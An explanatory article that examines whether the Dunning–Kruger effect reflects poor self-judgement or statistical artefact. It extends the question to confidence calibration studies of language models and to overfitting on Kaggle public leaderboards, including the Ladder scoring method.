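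Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 46 people at a shooting competition to answer ten questions about guns and to say how likely each answer was to be right. On average, their confidence was 28 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and people in the bottom quartile were overconfident too. However, that quartile had only eight people, and the same ten questions were used both to place them there and to measure their accuracy, so regression to the mean may have inflated their apparent overconfidence.

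A Covid-19 quiz shows how much people's self-judgements depend on the question they are asked. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 2,043 hospital visitors. The bottom quartile got about 35% of the questions right and the top quartile about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10, which is the classic Dunning–Kruger pattern. When the same people rated their certainty about each answer, the worst performers were much less certain than the best.

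In their own survey, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues gave 537 UK adults 30 true-or-false questions on viruses and probability. Metacognitive bias rose with knowledge, from about 2.0 out of 4 at the lowest score to 2.7 at the highest, and people more sceptical about official accounts of Covid were slightly less confident. The result extends the Edinburgh finding about confidence beyond students and puzzles, but the survey could not test the finding about efficiency because the questions did not meet the assumptions needed to calculate it.

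By contrast, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) report in *Unskilled and unaware* that low performers' confidence in their own estimates (their second-order judgements) rose with the size of their errors. This finding compares low performers with one another, so it can hold even if low performers as a group are less confident in their estimates than high performers.

### Whether poor self-judgement causes the pattern

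Even if poor performers have worse metacognition, that may not be why they overestimate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues tested this with a path analysis, which splits a correlation into the routes that could produce it. Skill could affect the error in a self-estimate through any of the three metacognitive measures. It could also affect the error through performance, because the error is the estimate minus the performance score.

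For relative estimates, the total effect of skill on error was −0.54. The route through performance contributed −0.69 and the metacognitive routes together contributed +0.15, so metacognition weakened the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Skilled participants had better sensitivity and more confidence, both of which went with higher self-ratings and so reduced their tendency to underestimate themselves.

The evidence for absolute estimates is weaker. In the planned model, performance contributed −0.17 and metacognition −0.12, and both confidence intervals included zero. Metacognition's contribution rose to +0.15 only after the researchers removed two of its measures from the model.

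McIntosh and colleagues then tried an unplanned model with performance alone and called its advantage "practically infinite". They compared the models by AIC, a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for more complexity. But AIC can only rank models of the same data. It fell by more than 1,200 points for each measure they dropped, about what one would expect from having one fewer variable to predict, so the comparison is weak evidence for the performance-only model.

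The path analysis shows that differences in metacognition did not create the pattern, at least for relative estimates, but it cannot explain why the self-estimates varied so little. The error is the difference between self-estimate and performance, so the path through performance must be strong whenever everyone gives nearly the same self-estimate.

An earlier experiment by the Edinburgh group, described in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, tested the cause more directly. People pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen, and the less accurate ones overestimated their success more. The researchers then gave large dots to inaccurate people and small dots to accurate people, so that everyone hit about half of them. The inaccurate people were still worse at judging individual attempts, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others. If poor judgement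 had caused their larger overestimates, these should have persisted. However, pointing at dots differs greatly from answering grammar or logic questions, and researchers can't equalise scores on those tests so neatly.

### Why self-estimates follow skill so loosely

The pattern that remains could arise if people of every skill level give similar estimates of their own performance and share a general bias. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) call this the noise-plus-bias account. They reasoned that the level of those estimates then determines which performers look most mistaken about their skill. People tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones, so a hard enough test should make the worst performers look accurate.

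In one experiment, researchers made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers. Participants rated themselves low, so the worst performers' estimates were now fairly accurate, while the best performers greatly underestimated themselves. A lack of insight specific to unskilled people cannot explain this reversal.

Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that Burson's team had chosen extreme and unfamiliar tasks. They pointed out that the 1999 tests were not easy either, with average scores between 49% and 66%, and that the worst students had still overrated themselves. But Burson's account depends on how hard a test feels. The bottom quartile on the 1999 card puzzles solved almost none but thought they had solved about half, so the test almost certainly felt easier to them than it was.

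The Edinburgh results show both versions of the pattern in the same people judging the same 90 puzzles. Participants' relative estimates averaged the 58th percentile, a little above the true average of 50, and the least skilled made the larger errors. Their absolute estimates averaged 62 out of 100, well below their average score of 78, and the most skilled made the larger errors. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that participants had not noticed how much they improved with practice.

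Ehrlinger and colleagues tested another explanation, that people know they did badly but prefer not to admit it. They offered students $100 for stating exactly how many of 20 logic questions they had answered correctly. No one won, and the estimates were no more accurate than those of students who had no such offer. A smaller prize for accuracy at the shooting competition did not help, and neither did telling students that a professor would interview them about their answers. These experiments were small, with 42 to 57 people each, but they suggest that wanting to be accurate is not enough. This fits both accounts, because an incentive does not give people information they lack.

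Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, found that motivation plays some role. After people took a test with visual puns, the researchers made the test seem either important or unimportant to their self-image. Poor performers overrated themselves less when the test seemed unimportant. The wish to feel good about oneself may therefore raise self-estimates even when a cash prize does not lower them.

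In their simulation, Greenberg and Cobeta flattened self-estimates by pulling them towards the average. They doubt that such a pull is entirely rational, because adults have had years of evidence about their own intelligence. They suspect that people at all levels react too little to this evidence, but they do not rule out Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

In a study of physical attractiveness, self-ratings were also flat in the same way. The theory that doing and judging require the same skill does not easily explain this, because being unattractive does not obviously make someone a worse judge of looks.

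A November 2025 study, *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, found that autistic participants judged their analytic thinking more accurately than non-autistic participants did. The study argues that a statistical artefact would have produced equal errors in both groups, so the difference supports Kruger and Dunning. But the size of the artefact could also differ between groups, because it depends on how closely self-estimates track scores and how inflated they are overall. The result is evidence that psychology affects the errors, which Burson's account also allows.

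### Tests for unequal errors and a bent line

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for signs of poor metacognition that noise and a general bias would not normally produce. They gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. If people with low scores judge themselves less well, their self-ratings should be more scattered. To check this, they used the Glejser test, which fits a line to the ratings and tests whether people's distances from it grow as scores fall. They also checked whether the line bends, as it would if self-ratings were unrelated to ability only among low scorers. They found neither sign and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

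Both tests can miss a real deficit. The Glejser test measures distances from the fitted line, so it ignores any error in the line itself. If poor metacognition raised self-ratings by a steadily larger amount as ability fell, the data would form a straight, shallow line with even scatter, and neither test would detect the problem.

Noise also reduces curvature more than slope. Suppose self-ratings depend on the square of the true score, with coefficient c. If true scores and noise are normally distributed, the coefficient for observed scores, measured from the mean, is cr², where r is the reliability. With a reliability of 0.7, the curvature falls by about half and the slope by 30%.

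The shape of the line also depends on the scale. A LessWrong post, *the dunning kruger of disproving dunning kruger*, criticises the self-rating method, in which people marked one of 25 columns in five groups labelled from very low to very high. Gignac and Zajenkowski had to convert those columns into IQ points. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that they had spaced the columns evenly when a scale based on the normal curve would probably have been more suitable. The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, reports that a new analysis using Hiller's preferred scale also found no evidence for the effect. The new analysis addresses the objection about spacing, but not the steady deficit that the tests cannot detect.

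Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the 1999 logic and grammar tests with much larger samples, more than 3,500 people in each of two studies. They built their models on item response theory, which predicts each answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In these models, people judge their own performance rationally from uncertain evidence. A model in which the ability to tell whether an answer was right depended on skill, as Kruger and Dunning had proposed, fitted the data better than one in which everyone was equally good at this.

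McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) report in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that metacognitive differences accounted for only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability, and made no visible difference to a quartile chart. In 2026, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues reviewed work of this kind, including papers from 2024 and 2025. They accept that some analyses suggest a real deficit among poor performers, but say it affects few people and is negligible in practice.

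The model comparison also measures something slightly different from the Edinburgh experiment. In Jansen's preferred model, low performers are worse at telling whether their answers are right, which resembles low metacognitive sensitivity. McIntosh and colleagues also found low sensitivity in low performers, but no sign of low metacognitive efficiency, which Jansen's team did not measure directly.

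### Dunning and his critics in *The Psychologist*

Dunning answered the Edinburgh critics in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), before their puzzle experiment appeared. He argues that they concentrated on one chart and ignored two decades of other research. He cites Feld's separate measure of skill, his own group's corrections for reliability, and Jansen's models, which he takes as support for the 1999 theory.

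He also gives examples that do not depend on the chart. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, but only three of them realised it before they watched a video of themselves, and only 17 did afterwards. Noise in the test scores explains this poorly. But if nearly everyone in the class expected to pass, those who failed would be wrong even if they were no worse at judging themselves than their classmates.

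Dunning's strongest example is people who apply a wrong rule. When asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people add £5 a year and answer £200, but the correct answer is £265. They are confident because they have a method, while people without one are more aware that they do not know. Dunning argues that such psychological conditions would not make the effect stronger or weaker if it were only statistical. He adds that the mistakes are real whatever their cause. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on a final exam had expected a B− on average.

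McIntosh and Della Sala reply that they never denied the pattern, only that it is evidence for Dunning's theory. They say that he uses "the effect" to mean sometimes the pattern and sometimes the theory. They also argue that removing double-dipping cannot remove all regression, because regression occurs between any two measures that are imperfectly correlated. For example, the shortest people in a group are not all the lightest, even if height and weight are measured perfectly.

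The critics also object that some of Dunning's evidence is circular. He had cited a survey in which the Americans who claimed to know as much as doctors about the causes of autism knew the least. The critics point out that a knowledge test containing the myths those people believe measures the same thing twice. They agree with him that following wrong rules can produce genuine overconfidence.

Both sides accept that poor performers usually overestimate themselves more than good ones do, and that noise in the test exaggerates the difference. They disagree about whether poor performers are less skilled at judging themselves. The Edinburgh puzzles are the best evidence that poor performers are not, but no one has yet reported metacognitive efficiency for the grammar and logic tests on which Kruger and Dunning based their theory.

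## Language models tested for the Dunning–Kruger effect

Since 2025, several studies have reported the Dunning–Kruger effect in language models. Models are convenient subjects because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and get a confidence rating with every answer. But most of these studies rely on a version of the 1999 chart, and the statistical objection to that chart also applies to models.

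### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models ranged from small ones, such as Mistral 7B, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but Ceylon, a rare one, had only 90.

The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer, and the researchers averaged these numbers. For relative confidence, the model saw two questions at a time and chose the one it was more confident of answering. Elo, the chess rating system, and a similar system called TrueSkill then turned these choices into a rating for each question, as if the questions were players. The researchers stretched the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. In both cases,

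overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

They calculated this for each model in each language, and for each model across all languages. The weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, had confidence well above their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Overconfidence was also greater in languages that models did badly in, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, confidence roughly matched accuracy or fell below it.

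Relative confidence doesn't suit this formula, because choosing between questions shows which ones a model rates as easier but not how many it expects to get right. A model that gives each of its answers more than a 90% chance of being correct could make the same choices as one that gives each less than 10%. The study suggests that strong models may be underconfident on this measure, but they would appear underconfident anyway if every model's average rating lay near the middle of the scale.

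### A model that always reports 85%

Absolute confidence doesn't have this scale problem, but it can produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern by arithmetic. If a model reports 85% confidence in every answer, and gets 50% of the Prolog questions and 90% of the Python questions right, it is overconfident by 35 points in Prolog and underconfident by 5 in Python. The chart would show the full pattern. But the model is no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in Prolog than in Python, because it reports the same confidence for all of them.

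The overconfidence in Prolog is real, and a programmer who trusted the 85% would be misled. But it isn't evidence that low skill damages self-judgement, because if confidence stays the same, every point of accuracy a model loses adds a point of overconfidence.

The study also uses accuracy twice, to order the languages and to calculate the error. But luck matters little with so many questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 5.3 for Ceylon's 90. Confidence that stays nearly the same across languages explains the pattern much better than bad luck does.

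Luck matters more in one of the study's extra checks. The researchers ran models repeatedly at a setting that makes answers more random, treated each run as a separate participant, and reported that the effect was strongest in this check. But runs of one model on the same questions differ in accuracy only by luck, so the unlucky runs will tend to look overconfident.

### Correlations that do not fit the conclusion

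If weaker models and languages are more overconfident, overconfidence should correlate negatively with accuracy. The study reports positive correlations, including 0.775 for ranks and 0.640 for the values themselves. It also reports that overestimation is higher where performance is better, which is the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

The table's headings may explain the sign, because they define overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which doesn't include accuracy. A positive correlation would then mean only that the difference between the two confidence measures increases with accuracy.

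The table also has identical figures for languages and for models, down to the last digit of the p-values (the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance). This must be a mistake, because there were 37 languages but only six models. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, so even a perfect match between two rankings has an exact two-sided p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003. The reported value for ranks is about 0.00000002, which is plausible for 37 languages but impossible for six models. Both sets of figures therefore probably describe the languages, so only charts support the comparison between models.

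The researchers write that the effect may be purely statistical, or may have a cognitive cause that people and models either share or do not share. They call for more research on the cognitive explanations, but their results do not rule out the statistical one.

### Five models compared with people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A program generated the questions by applying logical rules to facts from a public database, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The last column of the table below shows what the results would have been if every model had reported the group's average confidence, 92.6%.

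| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Overconfidence at a constant 92.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 94 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 94 | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 94 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 86 | 23 | 30 |
| o1 | 73 | 95 | 22 | 20 |

Assuming constant confidence reproduces the results almost exactly for every model except Llama 3.1. The least accurate model was the most overconfident because the models differed greatly in accuracy but hardly at all in confidence.

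People judged their own accuracy much better than the models did. In an online experiment, each participant answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000. Participants got 66% right, about the same as GPT-4o, and on average put their chance of being right at 70%.

Sun and colleagues use the name Dunning–Kruger for a different result, which they call the confidence gradient. This is the slope of a line fitted to a model's accuracy against its confidence in its answers. A gradient of 1 means a ten-point drop in confidence goes with a ten-point drop in accuracy. GPT-4o's gradient was 2.57. It was right about 80% of the time when it reported full confidence, but the fitted line puts its accuracy at only about 54% when it reported 90% confidence. Its overconfidence therefore grew from about 20 points to 36 as its confidence fell. The human gradient was about 0.5, and people who rated their chances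 at 50% were right slightly more often than that.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models misjudge themselves most on unfamiliar questions because they cannot tell what is missing from their training data. This may be true, but Kruger and Dunning described a different effect. They compared poor performers with good ones, whereas the gradient compares one model's more confident answers with its less confident ones. The gradient was steepest in o1, the most accurate model, and about half as steep in GPT-3.5, the least accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the result as an inverted Dunning–Kruger pattern.

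A steep gradient also means that small changes in confidence are informative. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 points, but when confidence fell by that much, accuracy fell by about 13 points. Users could partly correct for this by treating a small difference in confidence as a larger difference in expected accuracy, although confidence still explained only 7% of the variation in whether answers were right.

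Regression to the mean may explain some of the contrast with people. Random error in people's confidence ratings would flatten their gradient, because their most and least confident answers would differ less in accuracy than in confidence.

### Newer models and better tests

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested four newer models on four benchmarks. Kimi K2 got 23% of the questions right with an average confidence of 96%, while the other three got between 71% and 81% right. Ghosh and Panday see a Dunning–Kruger pattern in these results, but the pattern depends heavily on Kimi K2. Among the other three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate but was more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5.

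Kimi K2's scores are also suspicious. It got 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options would earn 25%, so the scoring program may have misread its answers. Some confidence figures are impossible. The study reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of 16.1, but numbers between 0 and 100 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 7.

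Scoring errors can change a study's conclusion. An early version of Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reported that the least accurate of four small models had the most informative confidence and the most accurate had the least informative. Human checks then showed that the scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

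Other studies use measures or samples that cannot support a general conclusion. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) drew a Dunning–Kruger chart for nine models that checked facts, but measured "perceived ability" as the share of claims on which a model gave a definite verdict. GPT-4o was right in up to 89% of the verdicts it gave, but it often gave none, which shows caution rather than a low estimate of its accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match exam answers to their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with 88% confidence. However, the test used only three exam answers, so even more than a thousand runs could not show how the models would do on others.

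In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) avoided noisy scores by asking eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age. The models also stated how likely each guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the actual probability from life tables. For a one-year margin, average confidence was 34% and the actual probability was 10%. For a 20-year margin, they were 81% and 92%. Between these two margins, confidence rose by only about 0.56 percentage points for each point of actual probability, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones even though luck did not affect the scores.

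The models' confidence varied much more than their skill. Ten of the eleven scored between 53% and 55%, but Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was 80% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 50%. Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with question difficulty, while the confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, changed much more.

Models seem to judge the difficulty of a task better than their own ability. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones predict their chances of success on computer tasks before starting. Each model then tried every task 32 times. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B 42%. Their average predictions were about 86% and 80%, so their confidence differed by only about 6 points even though their success rates differed by 31.

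When the same models attempted the harder benchmark, their predicted success rates fell almost as much as their actual ones. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### A design that would settle the matter

A better test would rank the models on one set of questions and measure their overconfidence on another, as the Edinburgh researchers did with people. This would remove the effect of luck, but the model that always reports 85% confidence would still look overconfident in Prolog and underconfident in Python.

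Researchers therefore also need to compare confidence with correctness question by question. If Kruger and Dunning's theory holds for models, weaker models should have lower metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′). Researchers can calculate this ratio for tasks with two possible answers.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) calculated metacognitive efficiency for three models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. When the task was to spot a missing "the", GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in efficiency were too small or uncertain to matter in practice. When the task was to tell speech from writing, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the highest d′ and the lowest efficiency. These results are evidence against a simple link between skill and self-judgement, but three models are too few to settle the question.

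In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If one model says yes and another says no, the first should be more likely to get the question right. But differences in confidence were almost uncorrelated with differences in performance (0.037 on general knowledge questions), and the small correlation disappeared between models of similar accuracy. One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models often solved its problems before rating their confidence.

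In six of seven further comparisons, the average confidence of all the models predicted a model's correct answers better than its own confidence did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found that leading models' predictions about their own behaviour matched smaller models' behaviour about equally well. If models of every ability rely on the same rough estimate of difficulty, they will give similar confidence ratings, and the weakest will be the most overconfident even if they are no worse at judging than the strong ones.

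Moran and Whiting did not directly test whether self-judgement improves with skill. A stronger study would combine separate question sets with a measure of efficiency across many models. The Microsoft study suggests a way to test the cause as well, by training models with different methods and checking whether their skill and their ability to judge their work always improve together.

### Overconfidence and a fall on a held-out test

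Neither quantity can stand in for the other:

overconfidence = stated confidence − score

fall = first score − held-out score

Leaderboards usually rank models by score, regardless of confidence. Suppose a model with a true score of 70% reports 70% confidence but scores 75% on a public test through luck. It looks underconfident by five points. On a held-out test of the same kind, its expected score is 70%, five points lower, even though its confidence was accurate. Another model might report 95% confidence and score 70% on both tests. It is overconfident by 25 points, but its score does not fall.

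## Kaggle: public and private scores from the same pool of data

Kaggle competitions give every entry two scores on separate data, much as the Edinburgh researchers measured skill on one block of puzzles and performance on another. The organizers supply labelled data for training and a test set without labels. Kaggle randomly divides the test set into a public part and a private part, and doesn't tell entrants which examples belong to which. Each submission is a list of predictions for the whole test set. During the competition, entrants see only their public scores. Kaggle releases the private scores after the deadline and uses them to decide the winner.

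Because the split is random, a drop from the public to the private score usually suggests luck or overfitting to the public part, rather than leaked answers or a harder test.

### How the two problems correspond

| Dunning–Kruger dispute | Kaggle competition |
|---|---|
| Test score that sorts people into quartiles | Public score that ranks the entries |
| Score on a second, separate test | Private score |
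| Luck in which questions the first test contains | Luck in which examples are public |
| Double-dipping: one score both groups people and measures their error | Taking the leader's public score as its true score |
| Self-estimate | No counterpart |

The last row limits the comparison. In the earlier formula for low scorers' overestimates, (1 − r) + r(1 − b), the first term came from noise in the test and the second from flat self-estimates. A Kaggle entry makes no estimate of itself, so only the first term carries over. If r is the reliability of the public score X, the expected fall is

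X − expected private score = (1 − r)(X − mean)

This is the retest formula rearranged. It applies equally to both ends of the ranking, although psychologists have mostly studied the bottom and leaderboard readers look at the top.

Unlike the Edinburgh participants, Kaggle entrants can see their first score, change their entry and try again. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site, notes that the public leaderboard shows each entrant's best public score. If a team submits fifty versions of a model, the leaderboard therefore shows the score of the luckiest one, although the versions usually resemble one another, which limits how much luck can add.

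### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used this design to look for overfitting in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared every submission's public score with its private one. Their most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy.

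They first plotted private accuracy against public accuracy for all submissions. Widespread overfitting would have made public accuracy keep rising while private accuracy levelled off. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two rose together and stayed nearly equal. The average difference was within two percentage points in 29 competitions, and the public score was about as likely to be lower than the private score as higher.

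An average over all submissions can hide a drop among the best ones, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% by public accuracy. In two of the four largest competitions, these submissions showed little sign of overfitting. In the other two, public and private accuracy differed by about one point, but in opposite directions. Public accuracy was higher in Allstate's Purchase Prediction Challenge, which had 59,657 public examples and 139,199 private ones. At the leaders' accuracy of about 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

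In their third test, they kept each submission's total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If chance alone caused the gaps, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the large competitions had too many small ones. The excess was greatest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among teams' first submissions.

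Overfitting would produce this order, since a team cannot tune its first submission to a score it has not seen. But choosing the top 10% by public score also selects lucky submissions, which would have larger gaps even without tuning. Many submissions are also near-copies of one another, so the same luck can be counted many times. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that some competitions had mild overfitting, typically less than one point of accuracy.

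Five competitions had larger average differences, and three of these had small tests. One had 90 public and 210 private examples, another had 209 of each, and the third had 400 public and 100 private. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 4 or 5 points in each of the three. Models that answer the same examples share much of this luck, so it could move a whole competition's average by more than two points without any overfitting. But chance should raise the private score as often as the public one, and the average public score was higher in all of these competitions, so tuning may have contributed.

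The other two exceptions did not divide their data properly at random. One used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so the test was effectively much smaller than it looked. The second used robot sensor readings, which the organizers had cut into sequences before assigning them to the two parts.

The competitions with other scoring methods had similar results. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of the exceptions to design faults, such as letting entrants know which examples were public. In a cancer competition, a team found the test data and its labels on a public website. The researchers tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

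### Beating a public leaderboard with random guesses

The lack of overfitting was surprising because adaptive reuse of a test set can, in theory, make its scores almost meaningless. Reuse is adaptive when entrants use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. The usual error formulas assume that nobody has used the test to choose the model. If an organizer scores k models, all fixed in advance, on n examples, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

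2k exp(−2ε²n)

For 1,000 models and 4,000 examples, this gives a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 points of the truth. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that breaks this limit without any machine learning. Suppose that the labels are yes or no and that 4,000 of them are public. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random guesses, which will all score close to 50%.
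2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%, about half of them.
3. Build a final list by taking the majority answer for each example among the lists that remain.

Each of the remaining lists matches the public labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list scores about 61% on the public part. It still scores about 50% on the private part, because the public scores contain no information about the private labels.

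Picking the best of the 1,000 random lists would give a public score of only about 52.6%. That smaller excess is the ordinary winner's curse, which grows roughly with √(log k / n). The attack's excess grows with √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions on the same test roughly doubles it.

Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit and rounds the scores it shows. But when Blum and Hardt studied it, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. They calculate that rounding would have to be as coarse as about 1.6 points to interfere with the attack on 4,000 labels.

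### How the Ladder limits what entrants learn

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only for a clear improvement. It works with error rates, so lower is better, and uses a threshold, η, that the organizer chooses:

1. Start with no best score.
2. Calculate the error rate of each new submission on the public data.
3. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
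4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Suppose η is one percentage point and a team's best error rate is 20%. If its next submission has an error rate of 19.6%, the team still sees 20%. If the one after that has an error rate of 18.7%, the team sees 19%. The team cannot tell whether the first change helped a little, did nothing or made the model worse, so it cannot build on small lucky differences.

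Blum and Hardt prove that this works by counting the possible histories of feedback. An error rate can fall by at least η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, and the entrant learns from the leaderboard only when those falls happened and what the new scores were. This allows far fewer possible histories than exact scores would, and so far fewer models that the entrant could end up submitting. Blum and Hardt then apply the formula for models fixed in advance to all of these possible models at once.

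With a suitable threshold, the Ladder's largest error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if entrants try to cheat. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness and improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Blum and Hardt also proved that no scoring method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. The winner's curse is of the same order, so the Ladder can control adaptive reuse but cannot remove luck from the winner's score.

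A good threshold is hard to choose beforehand, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. It compares each new submission with the previous best, example by example, and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. When they attacked this version on 4,000 public labels, it showed only a small bias. Even without a threshold, only about seven of 1,000 random lists submitted in sequence would be expected to set a new record, so the attacker has few lists to combine.

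They also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The Ladder changed only a few rankings in the top ten, and no entry there moved more than two places. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but it doesn't show how well the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the original public scores were not inflated.

The protection weakens if one entrant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

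Blum and Hardt suggest that honest entrants may behave as if the Ladder were already in place. If they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the old one, they ignore the small differences an attacker would exploit. This could explain why Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting.

### How far luck moves a team's rank

Teams can move many places when the private scores appear, even if their scores hardly change. Suppose that a competition has 3,000 public and 7,000 private examples, and that a team is right 90% of the time. Its two scores have standard errors of about 0.55 and 0.36 points. If teams share half of the noise variance, as in the earlier rule of thumb, the difference between a team's two scores varies by about 0.46 points relative to its rivals'. With 500 teams spread evenly over five points, there is one team every hundredth of a point,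 so a typical move is around 46 places even though no team has overfitted. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores instead of ranks.

Teams at the top may be further apart, but often not far enough for their order to be certain. Blum and Hardt took the ten submissions with the best public scores in the photo competition and used the private data to test whether the first differed significantly from each of the others. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant difference only for the eighth and ninth.

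*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and the public leader finished eighth. Researchers later estimated the noise by repeatedly resampling the test data. They found that the winner's place was secure and that second and third were clearly ahead of fourth, though luck could have decided their order. The team that fell to eighth said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results, so it had probably tuned its entry to noise.

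In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compared the winner's lead with the noise in scores in eight Kaggle competitions. They measured the lead as the gap between the winner and the entry at the top 10% mark, and the noise as the spread of the differences between public and private scores. The noise was larger than the lead in five competitions. In a sixth, scores fell on the private data by more than the winner's lead, which they attribute to overfitting. The lead was larger than the noise only in the remaining two. The comparison somewhat overstates the noise in the final ranking, because the difference between two scores includes the noise in both, while the ranking depends only on the private score.

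Small private tests make a fall in rank even harder to interpret. On MS MARCO, a leaderboard for search systems, the top public entry had an expected rank of third or fourth on private queries, depending on the measure (*MS MARCO*, 2021). But the private test had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 in the public one.

### AI agents as competitors

AI agents can now enter such competitions and try far more models than a human team. *MLE-bench* (2024) gives agents 75 old Kaggle competitions and compares their results with the private leaderboards, because some human entrants had overfitted to the public ones. However, *KompeteAI* (2025) points out that MLE-bench makes its test sets from the original training data. The agents therefore take different tests from the human entrants, so an agent's place on the old leaderboard can be misleading.

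Agents also choose among their own attempts, usually by scores on a validation set, data they hold back from training. In earlier work, longer searches eventually produced worse entries, and researchers blamed overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected noise instead. The agents had scored their models on changing splits of the data, so a lucky split could make a poor model look like an improvement, and the agent would then build on it.

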